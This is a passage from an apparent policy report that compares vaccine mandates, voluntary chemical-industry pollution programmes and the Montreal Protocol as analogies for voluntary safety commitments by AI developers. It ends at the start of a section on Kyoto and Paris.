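France increased the number of compulsory vaccines from three to eleven for children born from January 2018. *Assessment of the impact of the extension of vaccination mandates on vaccine coverage after 1 year* (Lévy-Bruhl et al., 2019) compared the first children subject to the law with those born a year earlier. Uptake of the first dose of meningitis C vaccine nearly doubled, from about 39 to 76 per cent. Measles vaccination had much less room to rise because most French parents already chose it.

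*Mandatory Vaccination in Europe* (Vaz and colleagues, 2020) compared 29 countries and found measles coverage 3.7 percentage points higher in those with a mandate. This difference is close to the Californian estimate, although the countries also differ in many other ways.

Mandates seem to raise measles coverage by a few percentage points, which can be enough to cross the herd immunity threshold. We can't tell from studies of mandates how much free riding there was beforehand, because a school requirement works equally well on parents who rely on others to vaccinate, parents who are mildly afraid of the vaccine and parents who keep forgetting the appointment.

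### American vaccination in late 2026

The United States still has school vaccination requirements, but coverage is falling. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Vaccination Coverage and Exemptions among Kindergartners* (2024, updated August 2026) puts measles, mumps and rubella coverage among children in their first year of school at 92.4 per cent in 2025–26. Parkinson gives the 2019–20 figure as 95.2 per cent.

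The exemption rate for at least one vaccine rose from 3.6 to 4.2 per cent in a year and exceeded 5 per cent in 24 states. Education Week (2026) reported that this was the fourth record year in a row and that the vast majority of exemptions were nonmedical.

About 280,000 kindergartners had no record of completing their MMR doses, but only about 155,000 had an exemption from any vaccine. At least 125,000 children were attending school with neither a complete MMR record nor an exemption. Some may have been vaccinated but lacked the paperwork, while others had probably missed appointments or had trouble getting one. Stricter exemption laws would not help these children, but schools could follow up on missing records and clinics could make vaccination easier.

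Parkinson reports that the CDC had counted 6,039 measles cases and nine deaths in 2026 by 24 November, compared with 2,289 cases and three deaths in all of 2025. Outbreaks accounted for 97 per cent of the cases. In the latest available breakdown, 96 per cent of patients were unvaccinated or had unknown vaccination status. On 17 November the Pan American Health Organization withdrew the United States' measles elimination status, which it had held since 2000. A country loses this status when the same strain circulates for at least twelve months.

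Putting the 2025–26 coverage into Bauch and Earn's formula gives an *r* of about 0.12, which means that American parents would have to believe, on average, that the vaccine is about an eighth as dangerous as measles. But the formula cannot produce the 95.2 per cent coverage of 2019–20, because self-interested parents would have stopped vaccinating at 93.3 per cent. Either the school requirements or something other than self-interest kept coverage above that level.

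Free riding also explains the latest decline in vaccination poorly. A free rider has more reason to vaccinate as measles becomes more common, yet exemptions rose along with cases. Parents may take time to react, and national figures can hide increases in vaccination near outbreaks, but growing distrust still fits the pattern better. Axios' *Kindergarten vaccine exemptions rose in 2025-2026* (2026) notes that the decline coincided with the Trump administration's efforts to make controversial changes to vaccine policy.

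In August 2026, Florida's health department proposed dropping its school-entry requirements for four vaccines, which protect against hepatitis B, chickenpox, Hib (a cause of meningitis) and pneumococcal disease, as Sheridan (2026) reported in *Florida seeks to repeal four vaccines from school entry requirements*. The proposal leaves the measles requirement in place because a state statute sets it, and the department cannot repeal the statute alone. The department had also proposed an exemption for moral and ethical beliefs but dropped it by October, according to Sexton (2026) in *Exemption for moral, ethical beliefs zapped from DeSantis administration's proposed vax rule*.

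A group of family doctors and several individuals have challenged the rule, arguing that the department did not follow proper procedures. The hearing is set for December 14–18 (WUSF, *Hearing for physicians' challenge to end vaccine requirements set for Dec. 14-18*, 2026). Florida's requirements therefore remain in force in early December 2026, and nobody can yet measure the effects of repeal.

### Why most parents vaccinate anyway

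Several countries have reached high coverage without compulsion. *Nash versus Kant* (De Donder, Llavador and colleagues, 2024) cites measles vaccination coverage of 97 per cent in Sweden in 2019, where vaccination is voluntary. It also gives recent five-year averages of 97 per cent for Germany, which had no measles mandate until March 2020, and of 92 per cent for the United Kingdom and 86 per cent for Mexico, which still have none. Voluntary programmes can exceed the threshold, but they don't do so reliably, and measles was still endemic in Germany in 2019 despite its high average coverage.

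De Donder and colleagues tested whether self-interest could explain such figures. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of six countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Canada and Mexico) and asked how likely and serious they thought the vaccine's side effects were, how dangerous they thought measles was, and whether they had vaccinated their child. They then compared a model in which self-interested parents consider what would happen if they alone changed their decision with a "Kantian" model, named after the philosopher Immanuel Kant, in which parents consider what would happen if everyone made the same change.

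On average, American respondents put the chance of a vaccine side effect at 4.8 per cent and thought it would reduce a child's well-being by about 15 per cent, an expected loss of 0.7 per cent. The median respondent thought measles would kill or severely disable 0.3 per cent of the children who caught it. De Donder and colleagues estimated that an unvaccinated American child had only a 0.045 per cent chance of catching measles before the age of five. Multiplying these two figures gives an expected loss from not vaccinating of about 0.00014 per cent, some 5,000 times smaller than the loss from vaccinating. Yet 83 per cent of the American parents said they had vaccinated their child.

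A few respondents with extreme fears probably inflate the average, so the typical parent faced a less lopsided choice. But the Kantian model matched behaviour better than the self-interested one in all six countries. In a second survey, in France and the United States, many parents gave herd immunity as a reason to vaccinate, whereas a free rider would treat it as a reason not to.

This is good evidence that self-interest alone predicts less vaccination than actually occurs, but weaker evidence that parents reason as Kant recommended. Both models include an extra benefit from doing what doctors advise and neighbours do, and De Donder and colleagues did not test a mixture of Kantian and self-interested parents. They also treated the United States as having no enforced mandate because exemptions are easy to get. But many American parents still vaccinate to meet a school deadline, so we can't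 count their decisions as purely voluntary. The German and British results avoid most of this problem.

People can also care about others, but only to a limited extent. De Donder and colleagues describe a study of flu vaccination by Shim and colleagues (2012), who estimated that people gave the risk to others about a quarter of the weight they gave the risk to themselves. In that model, coverage would be 27 per cent if people were purely selfish and 46 per cent if they did what was best for everyone. The estimated level of concern for others would raise coverage from 27 to 34 per cent, closing just over a third of the gap.

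Parents also influence one another. Standard models assume that each vaccinated child makes the next parent less willing to vaccinate. Bodine-Baron, Nowak and colleagues (2013), in *Conforming and Non-conforming Peer Effects in Vaccination Decisions*, contrast this with decisions in which parents respond to what their peers do. If parents mostly copy their neighbours, both high and low coverage can sustain themselves. This is much closer to an assurance problem than to a prisoner's dilemma, and a temporary mandate could have lasting effects by moving a community from low coverage to high. *Free Riding in Healthcare Through a Game-Theoretic Lens* likewise concludes that no single game describes all vaccination decisions, and lists trust, misinformation and social norms among the factors that influence them.

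### How AI developers differ from parents

Two doses of measles vaccine nearly always protect the child who receives them, even if nobody else is vaccinated, so most parents need little persuading. Developers benefit similarly from making their chatbots reliable, but much other safety work benefits them less. High voluntary vaccine uptake is therefore weak evidence that developers would do that other work voluntarily.

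Parents also don't compete with each other as AI developers do, and Bauch and Earn's model includes nothing like the race between developers. A family that skips the vaccine avoids an appointment and a sore arm, but it takes nothing from the families that vaccinate. In the model, one parent's refusal gives other parents more reason to vaccinate because it raises the risk of infection, whereas one developer's refusal in a race can give the others less reason to be careful.

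The small number of developers is partly an advantage. Millions of parents decide separately, and no parent's choice noticeably changes national coverage, so parents can't bargain with one another or threaten to stop vaccinating if others do. Five developers can bargain and can threaten to drop a commitment if others do, so they might sustain a promise that would fail among millions of strangers.

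But herd immunity against measles can hold when up to about 4 per cent of children miss the vaccine, as long as they don't cluster. If one of five equally large AI developers refuses to take part, 20 per cent of the industry is outside the agreement. Where safety depends on the least secure developer, as with the theft of a dangerous model, there may be no safe level of refusal.

Schools make a vaccine mandate unusually easy to enforce. Nearly every child enrols, the rule is the same for everyone, and a nurse or secretary can check a vaccination record in minutes. California's medical exemptions show that families can still avoid the requirement when a doctor has the power to excuse them. An AI safety requirement would depend much more on professional judgement, because no simple record can show that a model is safe.

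## Two programmes to cut toxic chemical releases

Pollution is harder to check than a vaccination record but easier than the safety of an AI model. Since 1987, American factories have had to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the reports in the Toxics Release Inventory. Factories must report whether or not they have joined a voluntary programme to cut releases, so economists can compare firms that joined with those that didn't.

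They have done this for two programmes from around 1990. The chemical industry created Responsible Care, and the EPA ran 33/50. Neither programme penalised firms that broke their promises.

King and Lenox (2000) explain in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a factory must report to the inventory if it has at least ten full-time employees and either makes or processes 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year or uses 10,000 pounds in some other way. The inventory covers more than 95 per cent of the chemical industry's production by volume. But factories supply their own figures. They also don't report how much they produce, so a fall in releases may only mean that a factory made less. Researchers usually adjust for this with the number of employees, a rough substitute for output.

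A pound of one chemical can also be far more dangerous than a pound of another. King and Lenox weighted each chemical in inverse proportion to the size of spill that triggers an emergency response under federal law. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.

### The chemical industry's code

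In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. People who did not live near the plants did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful company could do little to protect its own reputation.

The industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The code contained more than 100 management practices but set no limit on pollution. It required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. King and Lenox note that a company could comply by phasing out a solvent or by using less office paper.

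Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. Nobody from outside had to check it, and the association had not expelled any member for failing to keep the code. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Enforcement was weak partly because of competition law.

A chemical company could free ride on this arrangement whether or not it joined. Jennifer Nash, who has studied such codes, points out that firms can enjoy many benefits of a trade association, such as its lobbying, without joining. A company could also join, enjoy the better reputation and change very little. *Policing pollution*, a study of Responsible Care written for Australia's Criminology Research Council, suggested that the willing majority may comply with such a code only if someone forces the free-riding minority to comply too.

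The Responsible Care code seems to have protected the chemical industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one firm harmed other firms more after the industry's crisis, and less once the code existed. We can't infer from this whether the plants became cleaner, because the code may simply have reassured investors and the public.

### Why dirtier firms joined

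King and Lenox found that the firms in Responsible Care in 1990 were typically larger and better known than other chemical firms. Their larger size fits Olson's theory, but members also released more pollution than similar-sized firms in the same branch of the industry.

A dirty firm has more to learn from its competitors' methods than a clean one. It is also more likely to face lawsuits, protests and official attention. After an accident, it can point to its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice. That defence works only while outsiders cannot easily tell firms that follow the code from those that have merely signed it.

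Membership may also have brought a more direct reward. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does voluntary self-regulation provide regulatory relief?*, found that members received fewer planned inspections from the federal workplace-safety agency than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones. A firm could benefit from this even if it did nothing about its pollution.

The firms' different starting points make it hard to judge the code. A selection effect is a difference between members and non-members that existed before the members joined and can be mistaken for the effect of joining. Suppose that a member's plant releases 200 tonnes a year and a non-member's releases 100, and that both cut their releases by 40 per cent for reasons unrelated to the code. The member ends at 120 tonnes and the non-member at 60. The code seems to have failed if we compare these final levels, because the member still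 releases twice as much, but it seems to have worked if we compare the tonnes cut, because the member cut 80 and the non-member 40.

Comparing percentages avoids both mistakes here only because the two plants would have improved at the same rate without the code. If dirty plants have more easy cuts left to make, members will improve faster even without the code's help. If members joined because their pollution was unusually hard to cut, they will improve more slowly even if the code helps them.

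### Did members cut pollution faster?

King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 chemical firms from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the firms were members, and they owned about a third of the plants. The researchers calculated each plant's expected pollution from its size and branch of the industry, then measured how far its actual pollution was above or below that level.

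Members improved slightly more slowly than non-members, falling behind each year by a little over a twentieth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely firms differ. In a second test, non-members' annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have turned public attention towards firms that had not joined.

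To deal with the selection effect, they adjusted for firms' size, fame and initial pollution, then repeated the analysis comparing each firm only with itself over time. In this stricter test, the first gap was no longer statistically significant, but few firms joined or left during the period, so the test had little to detect. The before-and-after difference remained significant.

Both groups were getting cleaner, and the industry's total releases, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that the main causes were public pressure and more efficient production.

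Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with selection more directly. They studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001, and looked for instruments, meaning influences on a firm's decision to join that would not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied.

In the researchers' example, if local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care costs Dow less because it has already done some of the work. Dow is then more likely to join, which would bring in all its plants, including one in Louisiana. But the pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to cut pollution in Louisiana, so the researchers can compare pollution there with what they would expect at a similar plant outside the programme. For firms with only one plant, they used other instruments, such as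 whether the firm had belonged to the association before the code existed.

Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9 per cent. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase would cancel three to four years of that decline.

The method assumes that what Dow learns in New Jersey doesn't make it cheaper to cut pollution in Louisiana, which is questionable for a large company with its own engineers. The size of the estimate also depends on the data and method. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, studied 2,735 plants and put the effect on air pollution per employee between a 2 per cent fall and a 12 per cent rise. Both versions indicate that the code did not noticeably reduce pollution, but the evidence that it made pollution worse is weaker.

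### Accidents but not pollution

The code did better on industrial accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) compared members' plants with similar non-members' plants, using data on 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69 per cent reduction.

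The raw figures alone would lead to the opposite conclusion. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a presentation of the research, the same economists report 1.59 accidents a year per 100 plants for members and 1.12 for non-members. They estimate that members, who ran more dangerous plants, would have had 4.31 without the code. As an instrument for membership, they used the share of a firm's pollution that fell under strict federal air rules. A firm that had to cut this pollution anyway could join more cheaply, and the equipment it installed would do little to prevent falls or explosions.

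The 69 per cent estimate is uncertain because it is based on only about 300 serious accidents, and it falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. When the researchers instead matched members' plants with similar plants owned by non-members, they found that the code prevented only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year.

Still, a code without penalties might work better on accidents than on toxic releases, because an accident damages the firm's own plant, injures its workers and can raise its insurance costs. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that managers can prevent some accidents fairly cheaply by paying more attention to safety, and that the annual report to other chief executives encouraged them to do so. Cutting toxic releases often requires expensive new equipment, and much of the benefit goes to the plant's neighbours.

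Free riding among firms only partly explains the code's poor record on pollution. King and Lenox point out that the firms were trying to protect their shared reputation, and cared about pollution only so far as it damaged that reputation. A trade association can also improve public opinion with advertising, so even if every member had contributed its full share, the industry might have spent it on publicity instead of cutting pollution.

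### Outside checks after 2005

King and Lenox concluded that an industry code may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a firm and have no stake in the result. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report crediting their research with a direct role in reforming Responsible Care. In 2002 the association announced it would require outside certification. Audits began in 2005, and every member had to complete them by the end of 2007.

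In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) examined releases at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. They compared the change in releases at members' plants after certification became compulsory with the change at non-members' plants over the same years, using instrumental variables to adjust for firms' decisions to join. They found that compulsory certification had no discernible effect on releases.

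*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison of accidents at 1,136 plants belonging to 566 firms over the same period. It found no statistically significant change in the number or severity of accidents, even when it allowed for selection.

Certification tested outside inspection of paperwork and procedures, but not the penalties that King and Lenox had in mind, so it doesn't show that outside enforcement fails. The auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress. They did not require it to reach any particular level of pollution, so a company could pass without becoming cleaner. Vidovic and colleagues noted in a 2013 draft of their study that the association had still never expelled a member for breaking the code.

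Government rules also came to cover more of the code's activities, rising from 13 per cent in 1988 to 75 per cent in 2002, according to the same draft. By the time auditing began, the law required non-members to do much of what members had promised, so the two groups had less room to differ.

### The government's 33/50 programme

The EPA began the 33/50 programme in 1991 to cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals from their 1988 level by 33 per cent by 1992 and 50 per cent by 1995. According to Vidovic and Khanna's *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* (2011), the EPA wrote first to the 600 companies with the highest releases and then to about 7,500 others. Roughly 1,300 joined, and they had produced over 60 per cent of the 1988 releases.

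Companies did not have to accept individual numerical targets and could leave without penalty. Members received certificates and favourable publicity. According to Innes and Sam (2008), the EPA said that members would get no relief from normal enforcement and that companies outside the programme would get no extra scrutiny.

National releases reached the 50 per cent reduction target in 1994, a year early, and the EPA (1999) reported that the programme's goals had been exceeded. But the fall in the national total doesn't show how much the programme contributed, and Bi and Khanna (2008) give several reasons for doubt in *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases*.

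More than a quarter of the reduction between 1988 and 1995 had already happened by 1991. Two of the 17 chemicals damaged the ozone layer, and an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol, required countries such as the United States to phase them out by 1996. These two made up about 14 per cent of the 1988 total. Their releases fell by 86 per cent during the programme, compared with 40 per cent for the other 15, so they account for roughly a quarter of the overall fall.

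Congress had also classified all 17 chemicals as hazardous air pollutants in its 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act. Factories could therefore expect to have to install better pollution controls eventually, whether or not they joined 33/50.

Publicity also influenced companies. Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation* describes an advertisement that named major polluters. Companies featured prominently in it went straight to the EPA and promised to improve.

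### Why economists disagree about 33/50

Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program*, concluded that joining the programme had significantly reduced chemical firms' releases between 1991 and 1993. Members' return on investment fell at first, but investors expected higher profits in the long run. Morgenstern and Pizer, writing in *Resources* (2007), later reviewed voluntary environmental programmes in several countries and found effects of between zero and 28 per cent. 33/50's effect was well above the others.

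Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, disputed Khanna and Damon's conclusion. When they studied a wider range of manufacturers and accounted for the downward trend that had begun before the programme, they found that joining made no difference. Gamper-Rabindran (2006) left out the two ozone-depleting chemicals and found mixed results across industries, including higher emissions among some members.

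Later researchers looked at individual plants, because the EPA counted a whole company as a member even if only one of its plants took part. In Bi and Khanna's 2008 sample, participating companies owned 5,832 plants, of which only 1,033 had signed up. A study of companies therefore treats many plants as members even though they never signed up. It can also miss free riding within a company, where some plants benefit from the good publicity while others do the work.

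In *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, Bi and Khanna (2012) found that participating plants cut their releases significantly faster. Vidovic and Khanna found no such effect when they compared participating plants with other plants owned by member companies.

| Study | Sample | Comparison group | Treatment of selection | Effect of joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khanna and Damon | Chemical firms, 1991–93 | Firms that did not join | Statistical correction for which firms joined | Significant reduction |
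| Vidovic and Khanna, company study | Invited firms in 19 industry groups, 1991–95 | Invited firms that did not join | Model of the decision to join, with earlier reductions and the general trend taken into account | None found |
| Vidovic and Khanna, plant study | 2,034 plants of 197 member companies, 1991–95 | Member companies' plants that did not sign up | Comparison limited to member companies, with adjustment for past releases | None found |
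| Bi and Khanna | 12,463 plants in the 2008 draft, 1988–95 | Plants that did not sign up, whoever owned them | Instruments and adjustment for past releases | Significantly faster reduction; 35% faster in the draft |

The two plant studies can both be right. If a company's promise led it to clean up all its plants, comparing those plants would hide the benefit, because the ones that never signed up would improve too. Bi and Khanna's wider comparison avoids this problem, but it includes companies that never joined and may have differed from members in ways the data didn't capture.

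In the 2008 draft, only the plants that joined in 1991 cut their releases faster than plants that stayed out. Bi and Khanna suggest that latecomers may have benefited from the reputation early members had earned, which would be free riding. But some early members may have joined to get credit for reductions they were already planning. The programme may have sped up some early members' reductions, but it probably caused much less of the national decline than the EPA's totals suggest.

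### How a regulatory threat can be missed

The coming air rules put pressure on firms to join 33/50. Unlike in Segerson and Miceli's model, joining could not avert the law, because Congress had already amended the Clean Air Act when the programme began. But a firm could hope for better treatment when the EPA wrote the detailed standards, and Khanna and Damon found that the prospect of lower legal and compliance costs encouraged firms to join.

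The threat applied to every firm that used the chemicals, which makes its effect hard to see in these studies. Suppose the coming rules led members and non-members alike to cut their releases by 30 per cent, and joining the programme added nothing. A well-designed comparison of the two groups would correctly find that the programme had no effect, but it would miss the 30 per cent cut caused by the threat.

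The effect of compulsory reporting is hard to measure for the same reason. It exposed every large polluter to public pressure, so it may have reduced releases throughout the industry without creating a gap between members and non-members. The studies show that the voluntary promises added little, but not how much of the general decline came from the reporting law, the expected air rules or cheaper technology.

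### The case for codes without penalties

Supporters of voluntary codes argue that the codes help firms share good methods that others would willingly adopt. The accident results give this argument some support. In *How do Voluntary Pollution Reduction Programs (VPRs) Work?*, Sam, Innes and Khanna studied a similar benefit in 33/50. As Bi and Khanna report in their review of the research, members were more likely to adopt a system for finding and correcting the causes of pollution throughout the business, and firms with such systems reduced their releases further.

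A code can also prepare companies for later legal requirements. Responsible Care called for chemical plants to assess the risk of accidents, write emergency plans and train their staff. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, compare these measures with section 112(r) of the Clean Air Act, which requires plants to make similar plans for preventing accidents. Members that had followed the code would have had less to change.

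The overlap doesn't prove that the code led to the law. Bhopal had alarmed legislators as well as the industry, and Congress passed section 112(r) in 1990, only a year after the association adopted Responsible Care. An industry code can also delay legislation by reassuring people that the problem is under control. Nobody knows what Congress would have done without Responsible Care.

Morgenstern and Pizer think voluntary programmes make sense where a mandate lacks political support or would take a long time to introduce. But they found no convincing evidence that such programmes bring dramatic improvements, so they find it hard to recommend them where the public wants firms to change their behaviour substantially.

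### Why AI pledges are harder to measure

In 1990 about 130 chemical firms belonged to Responsible Care and well over 1,000 did not, which gave researchers a large comparison group. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger observe that when an industry has few firms, nearly all of them usually join a voluntary code at once, which makes the code's effects hard to identify. Frontier AI also has few firms. If every leading developer signs a pledge in the same month, we can compare each one's conduct before and after, but we can't easily separate the pledge's effect from the effects of new technology, public pressure or an expected law.

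The chemical studies were possible only because non-members published their pollution figures too. King and Lenox note that a similar study would not have been possible in many other industries. A law that required all AI developers to report the same safety tests and incidents would let outsiders make better comparisons, even if it set no safety standard. It would need clear definitions, because one developer might call something a "serious incident" that another never records.

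## The ozone treaty and the countries outside it

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, phased out two of the 33/50 programme's chemicals. No authority above states can make one join or punish it for breaking the treaty. Each country could have left the work to the others, yet every country eventually joined.

### From spray cans to a treaty

Manufacturers first used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as the cooling fluid in refrigerators, because the alternatives were poisonous or flammable. Later the biggest use of CFCs was as the propellant in spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. The ozone layer shields the Earth from ultraviolet light, so thinning it leads to more skin cancer.

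Sunstein (2007) recounts in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that American consumers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half before their government acted. In 1978 the EPA banned CFC propellants in all but essential products, and production of sprays containing them fell by nearly 95 per cent. European governments preferred voluntary codes with no regulation behind them. Britain was especially reluctant to regulate because it had a large producer, Imperial Chemical Industries, and earned foreign currency from CFC exports. The United States had accounted for nearly half of the world's CFC use in the mid-1970s, but Europe overtook it as the main source of emissions.

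In 1983 the American government began asking other countries to ban CFC sprays. This would have cost American firms almost nothing, because they already faced such a ban. The talks remained deadlocked through 1984. In 1985 scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40 per cent since 1957. The next year DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, publicly supported international limits.

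At Montreal the Americans wanted to cut CFCs by 95 per cent and the Europeans wanted a freeze. They settled on a 50 per cent cut by 1998. Three years after Montreal, in London, the members agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000.

### Why large treaties tend to be shallow

The economist Scott Barrett has done much to explain why agreements like this are rare. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, started from the fact that no third party can enforce a treaty between states. The treaty must therefore be self-enforcing, meaning that each country does better by joining than by staying out, and by complying than by cheating. Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) adds that members must want to carry out any punishment they threaten, since they can always renegotiate.

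Suppose the five developers in the first section's example are countries. Each can spend 10 on work that is worth 4 to every country, and the countries that sign a treaty decide together whether to do it. Three will sign, and each will net 2. If one of them left, the other two would lose 2 each by continuing the work, so they would stop, and the one that left would get nothing. The two countries outside the treaty get 12 each. Either would net only 6 by joining, so they stay out.

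The outcome changes with the value of the work:

| Value to each country of every 10 spent | Countries that sign | Total net gain if all five signed | Total net gain from the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 3 | 50 | 30 |
| 8 | 2 | 150 | 60 |

When the work is worth only 2.4 to each country, four countries cannot cover their costs without the fifth, so the treaty collapses if any country leaves. When it is worth 8, two countries can profitably carry on alone, so the other three can stay out, knowing the work will continue. The treaty in the bottom row does the most good but also leaves the most work undone.

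Barrett proved this more generally. If a contribution costs *c* and is worth *d* to every country, full cooperation is possible among at most 1 + *c*/*d* countries. With a cost of 149 and a value of 1, up to 150 countries can cooperate, but each gains very little. With a cost of 4 and a value of 3, at most two can.

Barrett also ran the model on the assumption that countries always keep the treaties they sign. This assumption led to little or no extra cooperation, because countries that wanted to free ride didn't sign.

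The model treats all countries as identical and the costs and benefits as fixed. Neither assumption held for the ozone treaty, which succeeded partly because one very large country had an unusually strong interest in it and partly because the negotiators changed the costs and benefits for everyone else.

### What acting was worth to the United States

Sunstein reproduces the EPA's estimates from the time. The money figures cover only the United States and are in billions of 1985 dollars.

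| | No controls | United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the United States | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Cost to the United States | – | 21 | 21 |
| Loss of ozone by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Loss of ozone by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

Much of the benefit came from preventing skin cancer, which the EPA expected to kill more than five million extra Americans by 2165 if nobody acted. Such a long-range forecast is very uncertain, and Sunstein grants that the agency may have wanted a favourable answer. But the estimated benefit of acting alone was 65 times the cost, so the United States would have gained even if the estimate were badly wrong. Sunstein therefore argues that ozone was never a true prisoner's dilemma, because the United States had no reason to free ride.

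The United States still had good reason to want a treaty. If it had acted alone, growing emissions elsewhere would have destroyed almost as much ozone by 2100 as if it had done nothing.

National self-interest may not be the whole explanation. Pielke (2012) cites the American negotiator Richard Benedick's history of the talks, in which officials at the EPA, NASA and the State Department pushed for controls despite White House resistance. The two accounts are compatible, since officials had to fight for the policy and a favourable study by the president's own economic advisers helped them win.

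### Payments, trade and substitutes

The case for joining was weaker for poorer countries. They used few CFCs but expected to need more as people bought refrigerators, and skin cancer is a smaller danger to people with dark skin. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* notes that India at first refused to join because it planned to expand its CFC production.

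The protocol gave developing countries ten extra years before their cuts began. From 1990 the richer members also paid them the agreed extra cost of complying, so a poor country lost nothing by joining. These payments had come to over $2.5 billion by 2009, according to Barrett's pamphlet *Negotiating the next climate change treaty*, published that year by Policy Exchange.

The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions meant that a country would lose by staying out. Members could not trade CFCs, or products containing them, with non-members. The protocol also limited each member's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports, so producers outside the treaty could not expect to take over the markets that members' producers had left.

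In the five-country example, where the work is worth 4 to each country, suppose each member's refusal to trade lowers an outsider's payoff by 2.5. When three countries have signed, an outsider gets 4.5 instead of 12, and it would get 6 by joining. So the fourth country joins, and the fifth then has even more reason to follow. If each refusal lowers the payoff by only 1.8, the fourth country would stay out, since it would get 6.6 outside and 6 inside. But if it did join, the fifth would join too, since it would get 8.8 outside and 10 inside. Trade restrictions can turn a free-riding problem into an assurance problem, in which membership grows by itself once enough countries have joined.

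The members never had to use the restrictions. Barrett's explanation is that outsiders believed the threat, because members feared losing production to them and would have been glad to block their goods. A threat to start emitting CFCs again would have been much less believable, because carrying it out would have harmed the members' own citizens.

Industry had its own reasons to want equal rules. DuPont warned that a treaty with too few members would move production to the countries outside it. The firms that made CFCs were also the best placed to make the substitutes, and the treaty created a market for those substitutes while closing the one for CFCs. Sunstein is unsure exactly why DuPont changed its position in 1986. CFCs were not especially profitable, and bad publicity probably mattered too.

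### Universal membership and a hidden breach

Every country has now ratified the protocol, as Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) notes, and a worldwide ban on producing CFCs has been in force since 2010. Emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals had already fallen by over 95 per cent before then, according to Sunstein. The 2025 ozone hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was worse, and NOAA (2026), the American oceans and weather agency, attributes this to the weather. Full recovery could still come up to a decade late, partly because of emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials.

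Economists disagree about how much of this the treaty achieved. Many countries cut their emissions before it took effect, and by more than it required, so some researchers concluded that it only formalized what its members would have done anyway. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared expected emissions with and without cooperation and reached the opposite conclusion. The early cuts don't settle the matter, because governments and firms may have made them in anticipation of the treaty, much as firms respond to the threat of regulation.

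The protocol's monitoring faced a hard test in 2018, when scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for about five years. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, written by some of the researchers, attributes most of the increase to eastern China and calls a violation of the protocol very likely. NRDC's *Emissions of Ozone-Destroying CFC-11 Back on Decline (Pt. I)* says that factories probably made the gas illegally for insulation foam.

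In *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021) tracked these emissions using air measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, and a computer model of how the atmosphere carries gases. Emissions began to fall soon after scientists warned about them.

Monitoring exposed the breach, but only after several years, and it helped that two stations were close enough to detect the gas. Emissions from eastern China did not account for the whole global increase, and nobody has fully explained the rest. The trade restrictions did not help, because they applied to non-members and China was a member. Members have since taken steps to measure emissions in more regions, but Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the world is losing its ability to track the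 ozone layer's recovery.

### Kyoto and Paris

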